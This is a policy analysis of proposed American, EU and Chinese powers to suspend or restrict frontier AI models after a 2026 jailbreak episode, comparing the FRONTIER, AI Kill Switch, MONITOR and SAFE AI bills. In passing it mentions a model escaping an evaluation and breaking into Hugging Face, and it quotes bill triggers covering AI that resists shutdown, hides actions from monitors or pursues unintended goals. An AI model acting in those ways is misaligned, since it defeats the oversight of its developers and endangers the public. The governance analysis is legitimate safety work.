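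The government could make reporting compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force's charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would remove the disadvantage honest companies face when they disclose what others hide. But a developer could still avoid finding a problem by not looking for it, so the law also needs to require tests and protect employees who report concealment. Anthropic's framework includes both measures.

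The government can promise not to fine a developer for a flaw that the developer reports promptly, and to give it the first chance to fix the flaw unless waiting would be dangerous. It cannot promise to ignore what developers report, because it may have to act on a report alone, for example if a company says its model has escaped from a test and is attacking other computers. If the number of reports falls sharply after an order, or outsiders keep finding flaws that developers already knew about, companies have probably decided that reporting flaws is too risky.

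### Secret evidence

Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, so the Cato Institute goes slightly too far when it argues that a company cannot ask a court to review the government's decision if officials do not have to publish their reasons. But Legion's best arguments were about the meaning of the law, and it would have struggled to dispute technical evidence it had never seen.

The government could publish a short summary immediately and give the full evidence to the reviewer, the congressional committees, and the developer's cleared staff and lawyers.

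Much of the remaining secrecy should be temporary. Once the developer has blocked a jailbreak and software companies have repaired the flaws it exposed, publishing the evidence should do little harm. The law could then require publication, except for details the reviewer agreed were still dangerous. Officials would have a good reason to check their evidence before signing an order if they knew outside experts would eventually read it.

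## Bills and laws that grant the power

No American statute expressly lets an official take a frontier model off the market. Four proposals in Congress would create that power, and the European Commission already has it. The American proposals differ most in whether officials may act before anyone is harmed and how soon a court can review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure and would correct many of the June order's faults, but a developer's model could still be off the market for weeks before the developer could bring an ordinary court challenge.

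### Four American proposals

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

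Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and one Republican published on 2 December, is still a discussion draft.

The table's details on MONITOR and most of those on SAFE AI come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash marks a point their comparison does not cover.

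| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI setting some limits |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened outside testing | A developer wants to release an advanced model | In an emergency, a serious and immediate danger; otherwise, a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
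| Scope | Development, release, internal use and existing access | Systems the company offers to others, including existing access | Release | Release and internal use |
| Less drastic remedies | Limits on particular users, uses or channels; required safeguards | Suspending particular accounts or patterns of use; other proportionate steps | — | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; required human oversight |
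| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit | — | — |
| Court review | Mostly only after a final order | Federal appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days | — | — |
| Effect on state law | Blocks new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | No clause overriding state law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

### When the FRONTIER Act allows an order

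Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

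- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds would rule out an order over minor hacking. The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This doesn't require the disaster itself to be near, so a Secretary could argue that a model that might enable an attack in two years already poses a present risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

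Outside assessors can start the process. The largest developers, above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds, would have to retain an assessor licensed by Commerce. An assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and can do so against any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce may raise that threshold but not lower it, so a developer whose models all fall below it would be exempt even if one of them had the same dangerous ability.

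### How a FRONTIER order would work

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without any technical assessment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings and reasons. If Commerce had published a relevant test method, it would have to use it and include the results. A final order would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. A restriction could therefore last 135 days before its first renewal.

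Every order must describe the danger, the conditions for ending the restriction and any fix that would remove the risk. An order can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels. The bill does not require the Secretary to start with the narrowest measure, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. If a developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Had Anthropic asked on the day of the June order, the deadline would have been 26 June, the day Commerce exempted Mythos's trusted partners.

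The bill's weakest part is its process for reviewing orders. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the evidence and show that it is adequate, but also picks the hearing officer. No court may review a provisional order until there is a final order, unless the challenger argues that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional.

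The June order lasted 18 days. Under this bill, it could have begun and ended before the Secretary had to decide a hearing and before an ordinary court challenge was possible. The public might not have seen it, because the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, but Congress would have received a copy within three days.

The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that reason, the developer could go to court immediately. This protection is valuable, but it applies only when officials rely in substantial part on a risk of that size. An official who alleged a smaller danger, such as foreign spies using a model to steal files, could still use export law, which has weaker safeguards. Officials would therefore have more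 freedom to restrict a model when their case was weaker. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any restriction based on what a model can do.

### What the November revision changes

The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause is aimed at laws such as California's, New York's and Illinois's. The clause does not mention emergency shutdowns, so a state could probably still give its own officials the power to order them.

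Trahan proposed a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revision would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones. Ten days later, Trahan had published a summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

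Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The rewrite may have dropped the July time limits and court rules. Obernolte, the Republican who did most to write the bill, has not formally backed the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large companies keep the technical ability to stop their AI systems, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year, so it could add a cheaper model that proved dangerous.

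After a "covered incident", DHS could order the company to use this ability. An incident qualifies if an AI system does one of these things outside structured testing:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
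- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses both the dispute over Anthropic's models, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law", and the break-in at Hugging Face. It fits neither case well. Officials acted in June over what Fable might help someone do, when no incident of the listed kinds had been reported.

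The break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover it. DHS could argue that the test was no longer structured once the model had left its controlled environment. That argument is reasonable, but the sponsors wrote the bill in response to this incident and should make sure the text plainly covers it.

The bill's range of remedies is its best feature. An order must be proportionate to the incident. When DHS decides which measures companies must be able to take, it must consider options such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. The last option could let a hospital that relies on a model keep operating with the older version.

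However, the orders don't expire. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and if DHS does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, apparently from the first day, which is much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the court has no deadline for ruling, and the order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it.

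The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would bar other agencies from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law they act under expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so a DHS order against a model attacking the power grid could be unenforceable.

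### Approval before release, and government evaluators

MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A similar earlier bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would have required developers to submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

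MONITOR has the advantage of replacing informal permission with a public rule. But it relies on independent verification organisations to test models, and their tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas.

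Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

The draft is also the first of these bills to directly address the pace of AI development. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which none of the other bills would allow. This is a large power to give CAISI, which the Atlantic Council describes as underfunded.

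The draft's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, Commerce could stop models well over a year before it had the people best placed to advise it on which ones to stop.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and describes the emergency authority as targeted. The draft's time limits and appeal rules will determine whether it fulfils that promise. They matter most in the first 18 months, when Commerce would have the authority without much of the expertise needed to use it.

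### Anthropic's rival draft

Anthropic has circulated a bill to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

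Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second point is probably right in practice, because the Commerce Department took Fable offline within hours on a doubtful reading of export law, and under Anthropic's draft it would have needed a judge's approval.

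But Anthropic's June framework had already offered legislators the option of making the agency go to court, so the draft is not simply a retreat from it. The draft's narrower list of dangers is harder to defend. The framework covered automated research that could make other risks worse, but the draft doesn't include it as grounds for a halt.

### One jailbreak under each bill

Suppose a customer reports a narrow jailbreak in a public model that runs on its developer's computers. It gets the model to find flaws in some test code and write one working exploit. Other public models can do the same, and nobody has used the jailbreak in an attack. These facts are close to Anthropic's account of what happened in June.

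Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Secretary should not be able to justify an order, because one exploit for test code is far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The developer could also argue that the model's help is "publicly available" because its rivals offer the same help. The bill is unclear on whether help from rival models counts. The test in the weapons clause is only whether the help is publicly available, but a separate exception for public information applies only if the information comes from a source other than a foundation model.

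In practice, though, the Secretary could make a preliminary determination that the danger existed, and no court could review whether the evidence supported it until a final order was issued. The developer might lose the hacking function, or the whole model, for up to 45 days. Its best protection would be to repair the flaw quickly, because the Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions.

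DHS could not lawfully issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because no covered incident has happened. The customer's work would probably count as structured testing. Some supporters, such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describe the power more broadly. In the sponsors' release, he describes the government acting when a deployed system poses a "credible risk". The bill uses that phrase only for the controls companies may have to maintain, and the emergency power requires an actual incident.

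If someone used the jailbreak outside a test, DHS could argue that a model ignoring its developer's rules was pursuing an unintended goal. If courts accepted this, almost any successful jailbreak could become a covered incident. Congress should state that a user's misuse counts as one only if it causes serious harm.

If MONITOR was in force when the developer released the model, the model would already have approval. The regulator could withhold approval from the next version until the developer fixed the flaw, but it could remove the current version only if it had the power to suspend an approval. Without that power, a licensing law could do little about a model already released.

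Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Department would have to show a serious and immediate danger, which is difficult when weaker models can do the same thing. Once government evaluators were working inside the companies, they could repeat the test on rival models within days. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would very probably refuse to halt the model.

If the jailbreak exposed an unknown flaw in software that half the country's banks use, the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would probably let Commerce act before an attack. Anthropic's draft might too, if a judge agreed. DHS would have to wait until someone used the jailbreak, and perhaps until the damage reached $100 million.

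### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's computers would presumably mean switching off access in Europe, but it would be impossible to recall a model whose weights have been published.

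A company that does not comply with a "request" can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the power is stronger than the word suggests. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission would normally act in steps. It can demand documents and then evaluate the model, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can accept the offer and make it binding. Developers usually have at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. This process is slower than the June order but gives the company a much better chance to propose a narrower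 remedy.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which are harsher. It requires only that any request be necessary and appropriate. The general principle of proportionality would still stop the Commission from recalling a model if a filter would be enough. But a clear evidence threshold for recall would protect developers better, and so would an expiry date, which the article also lacks.

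Developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package shortly before enforcement began. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The amendments did not change the recall power, which the Commission does not appear to have used in the first four months of enforcement.

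### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer might therefore need a licence to install such a model on servers in Singapore, but a customer in Singapore could keep using it over the internet.

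The June order in the United States did the reverse, cutting foreign users off from a model whose weights had not left Anthropic's control. China's approach is easier to apply, because a developer knows when it sends a model abroad but may not know who is typing a prompt. It also reflects a different priority, since the draft lets Chinese companies sell remote access to their models worldwide while keeping the models themselves. That protects the technology far more than it prevents misuse, although the ministry has given preventing misuse as one of its aims.

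Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If officials used that process to delay the best Chinese open-weight models, closed American models would keep their lead for longer, and an American restriction would provide more time. But defenders who rely on Chinese models would lose a useful tool. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

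### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When Democrats take over in January, bills that Congress has not passed will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before that happens, but the bill was still in committee on 26 November. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The FRONTIER Act has also moved more slowly than its sponsors hoped. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. Neither bill looks likely to pass this year.

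The President is a bigger obstacle than the legislative calendar. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, they would normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

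Trump also has a practical reason to refuse, because the FRONTIER Act would limit his officials' current freedom to ask for restrictions without meeting deadlines or publishing reasons. Hashim and colleagues report that his task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Still, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in several areas, including mandatory kill switches. Another serious incident could change Trump's mind, and he might accept a narrow emergency power more readily than licensing.

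Any bargain will have to deal with state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would have let the federal government block models and would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three broad bills (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI) would override stronger state laws. Keeping those laws makes the bills more attractive to Democrats but removes the main thing technology companies wanted in return for federal rules.

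It is also unclear who will write the new Congress's bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own authority. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is likely to have a lot of influence over the bill. In October she set out her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

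States may act first. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and allow limits on the use of AI to build better AI. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, so California could easily enforce an order against them. If the order cut off users in other states, the companies could argue that California was unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond its borders.

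## Judging whether a restriction reduced risk

The US government has published no evidence that its 2026 restrictions prevented an attack. Their clearest benefit was a stronger filter on Fable 5, and their clearest drawback was that security teams couldn't use Anthropic's best models for two to three weeks. The government has not published measurements of either effect, so either could be larger than it looks.

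### The comparison to make

To judge whether a restriction reduced risk, evaluators can compare the harm people did using all models with the harm they would have done without the restriction. Counting only misuse of Fable would make any shutdown look like a complete success, because nobody could misuse Fable while it was offline.

Suppose developers catch 200 accounts a month using one model for hacking and 300 using rival models, and both figures are growing by 10 per cent a month. Officials suspend the first model, and the next month developers catch 440 accounts using its rivals. Without the suspension, they would have caught about 550, including 220 using the suspended model. The suspension therefore prevented 110 cases rather than all 220, because the other 110 misusers switched to rivals. Those who switched may have done less damage with a weaker model, so evaluators need to know how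 serious the cases were as well as how many there were.

Losses to defensive work should be measured the same way. A security team that switches to a rival model loses only what the restricted model did better, plus the time it takes to switch.

Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. They often extend the earlier trend, but Fable had been on sale for less than four days, which is too short to establish one. They can also compare the restricted group with a similar group that kept or regained access. When Commerce let more than 100 American institutions return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, Anthropic's other partners had to wait, and an evaluator could compare how many flaws the two groups repaired over the next month. But officials chose who returned first, and they may have chosen organisations with better security teams. In future, if several organisations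 are equally suitable and cannot all return at once, officials could draw lots for the order.

### What changed in Fable

The main technical change was the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report hacking jailbreaks in Fable, and began creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The programme and the team may matter more than the classifier, because they could help with jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

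The classifier made Fable worse at ordinary programming. *False Positives*, a trade press article from July, describes a case in which Fable would not look for unused code without first handing the task to the older Opus 4.8. Words such as "hook" and "unsafe" could trigger a block, even though "unsafe" is a keyword that programmers routinely use in the language Rust.

Users also complained that Fable refused basic biology questions after its return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order probably did not cause these refusals, since Fable had strict biology filters at launch.

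It is unclear how much safer Fable became overall. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its July tests, but it had not published the same test on the June version. Anthropic says CAISI rated both the old and new safeguards highly, which suggests the difference was modest.

The limits on GPT-5.6 burdened customers less, but their benefit is even harder to judge because Altman did not describe the changes OpenAI made, and no one had publicly reported a flaw for the company to fix.

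### What defenders and customers lost

Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that many companies with access were using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She warned that attackers would soon learn to make full use of frontier AI, and that the order shortened the time left to prepare.

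AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If that lag is 4 to 7 months, the organisations that regained access to Mythos first lost roughly 7 to 11 per cent of their preparation time, and those that waited longer lost more. But defenders still had other models, so they could still do some of their work while they waited.

Security experts also feared lasting damage, and some told Axios that developers might try to avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Fable's new filter fits that prediction, but by August Anthropic and OpenAI were offering defenders more ways to use their hacking models. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government predicted that developers would stop cooperating with government testers. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead cooperated more, though this may be partly because they fear another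 order.

Not every security expert thought Mythos should always stay available. In June, Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, opposed restricting it but thought later models might be dangerous enough to justify limits. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* cites a report that some signers of the June open letter had warned in April about the dangers of Mythos. A signer could think a model is dangerous and still want defenders to have it.

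Opus 4.8 stayed available, so ordinary customers lost less than the word "shutdown" suggests. Companies that had built products around Anthropic's models, such as Legion LegalTech, were probably the worst affected, though no court tested Legion's account of its losses.

### What people could use instead

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared four models on two hacking tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters, so the scores measure what those models can do without the filters that members of the public would face.

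| Model | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive score | Access during the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (predecessor of Mythos 5) | 57.2% | 65.6% | Never open to the public |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | Open to the public, with filters |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | Open to the public, with filters |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | Weights free to download from 16 June |

GPT-5.5 was a good substitute for defenders who wanted to find flaws. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had also found it roughly level with Mythos Preview on expert hacking tasks, with GPT-5.5 passing 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. But anyone who wanted to build complete attacks had no equal substitute, and the best open-weight model was far behind. The order could therefore have kept a valuable capability from attackers if the bypass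 had unlocked Mythos's full ability to exploit flaws, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Open models improved quickly over the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 captured AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, months after Mythos Preview first did so. K3 was still well behind the best American models. It never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench, while they did in about half the tasks.

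By September, an American developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee concludes that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a broader measure of hacking ability, still put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October. Either way, withdrawing a model like Mythos Preview would achieve much less today than it would have in April.

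Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. In May, Epoch AI put it at four months on average, while CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, was about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models on public questions. Officials should use estimates for the specific ability that worries them and prefer those based on tests that developers have not seen.

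Attackers already use open models. The House committee cites public reports that the hackers who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Withdrawing a closed American model would not have stopped them from using that tool.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

American companies now use Chinese models heavily. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-July these models processed 58 per cent of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60 per cent of American tokens on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

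These figures do not show that the June order drove customers away. American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in the year to August, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of a few weeks in June from changes in the other eleven months. Some companies had also switched well before the order. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", as quoted in an April letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

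Price is a better-supported explanation. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though Opus got further. Companies also like that they can retrain open models on their own data.

OpenRouter's data reflect the whole market imperfectly. They exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, which can understate Chinese models' share, and customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, which can overstate it. Because OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, one company that processes millions of documents with a cheap model can outweigh thousands of people who use an expensive model for hard problems.

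The restrictions may still have led some customers to choose Chinese models. In July the House Select Committee on China warned that companies and defenders should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and Chinese ones. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, thought the limits could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes with evidence that customers switched because of the order. Political pressure can also drive customers away from Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, an American coding company that built a product on a Chinese model, is considering phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk".

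### How foreign governments and firms responded

The European Union's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Next Web (2026) reported that European officials negotiated with the White House rather than Anthropic to regain access. Politicians who agree on little else, including France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders, called for Europe to control more of its own AI (AI Frontiers (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

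Europe may find that hard to do. The Decoder reports that some European researchers want heavy joint investment in European models, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe also lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. Public statements made within days of the order are weak evidence of a lasting change. Spending on European models, or new contract terms that guarantee access, would be much better evidence.

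If allies build their own frontier models, an American order will cover a smaller share of frontier models. That loss of coverage would not appear for years, so an evaluation done soon after a restriction would miss it.

Chinese developers saw the order as an opportunity. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 within a day of it, and the company's founder called restrictions on frontier models "deeply regrettable", according to aicentral in *Investor and Informant*. Zhipu's shares closed up 33 per cent the following Monday. Investors may also have been reacting to the new model, so the rise does not measure how much Zhipu gained from the order.

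According to the newsletter, the order may also have helped by stopping Chinese developers from training their models on Fable's answers. A complete shutdown does this better than a ban on foreigners because it also cuts off people who hide their location. But the benefit lasted only as long as the shutdown.

### Two readings of the June order

On the favourable reading, the order worked as insurance. Officials had a report of a way to bypass the safeguards on one of the world's best models for hacking, and Amodei would not withdraw the model. Eighteen days later, the company had a new filter and had promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks. Customers could use other models in the meantime. The absence of a disaster does not prove that the precaution was unnecessary.

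On the unfavourable reading, the order fixed a problem that barely mattered. Weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do, and the filter that fixed the problem made Fable less useful to honest programmers. Anthropic could probably have installed that filter while the model stayed online, as it did when it adjusted the biology filters in August. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos, although the reported bypass concerned Fable's filters. Foreign governments also learned that they could lose access to American models overnight.

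The evidence better supports the unfavourable reading for Mythos throughout. For Fable, the favourable reading is reasonable for the first few days, but the unfavourable one is better supported after that, because officials had by then had time to try Amazon's examples on other models. This judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests. The case for withdrawing Fable would be much stronger if the National Security Agency had found that the bypass also worked against well-defended systems.

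### What one short episode cannot show

Suppose that, without a shutdown, criminals would use a model like Fable for a major attack twice a year on average. The chance of no such attack in any 19-day period would be about 90 per cent. If a shutdown halved the rate of attacks, that chance would rise only to about 95 per cent. Nineteen days without an attack are therefore almost equally likely whether or not the shutdown works.

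During the shutdown, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, OpenAI updated its own hacking model on 22 June, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. Even good data on attacks or customers from those weeks would mix the effects of the shutdown with the effects of these other changes.

A government would learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as blocked requests, banned accounts and repaired flaws. It should arrange in advance to collect figures on these events from all the main developers, because a shutdown can move misuse from one company to another.

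| Data | Who has it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse reports and banned accounts | Developers and cloud providers | A company that looks harder finds more abuse |
| Attempted and successful attacks | Security firms, victims and government agencies | Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used |
| Jailbreak reports and the cost of finding a jailbreak | Developers and outside testers | A new reporting programme raises the number of reports |
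| Time taken to repair flaws | Software companies and their customers | A published fix protects nobody until users install it |
| Customer switching | Developers, resellers and services like OpenRouter | Price cuts and new models also make customers switch |
| Harmless requests blocked | Developers | Users who give up stop appearing in the figures |

Repair times deserve the most attention, since the best argument for a restriction is that it gives defenders a head start. Officials need to record when someone finds a flaw, when the software company publishes a fix and when users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. If users receive fixes no faster during a restriction than before it, the restriction is not giving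 defenders the benefit officials promised.

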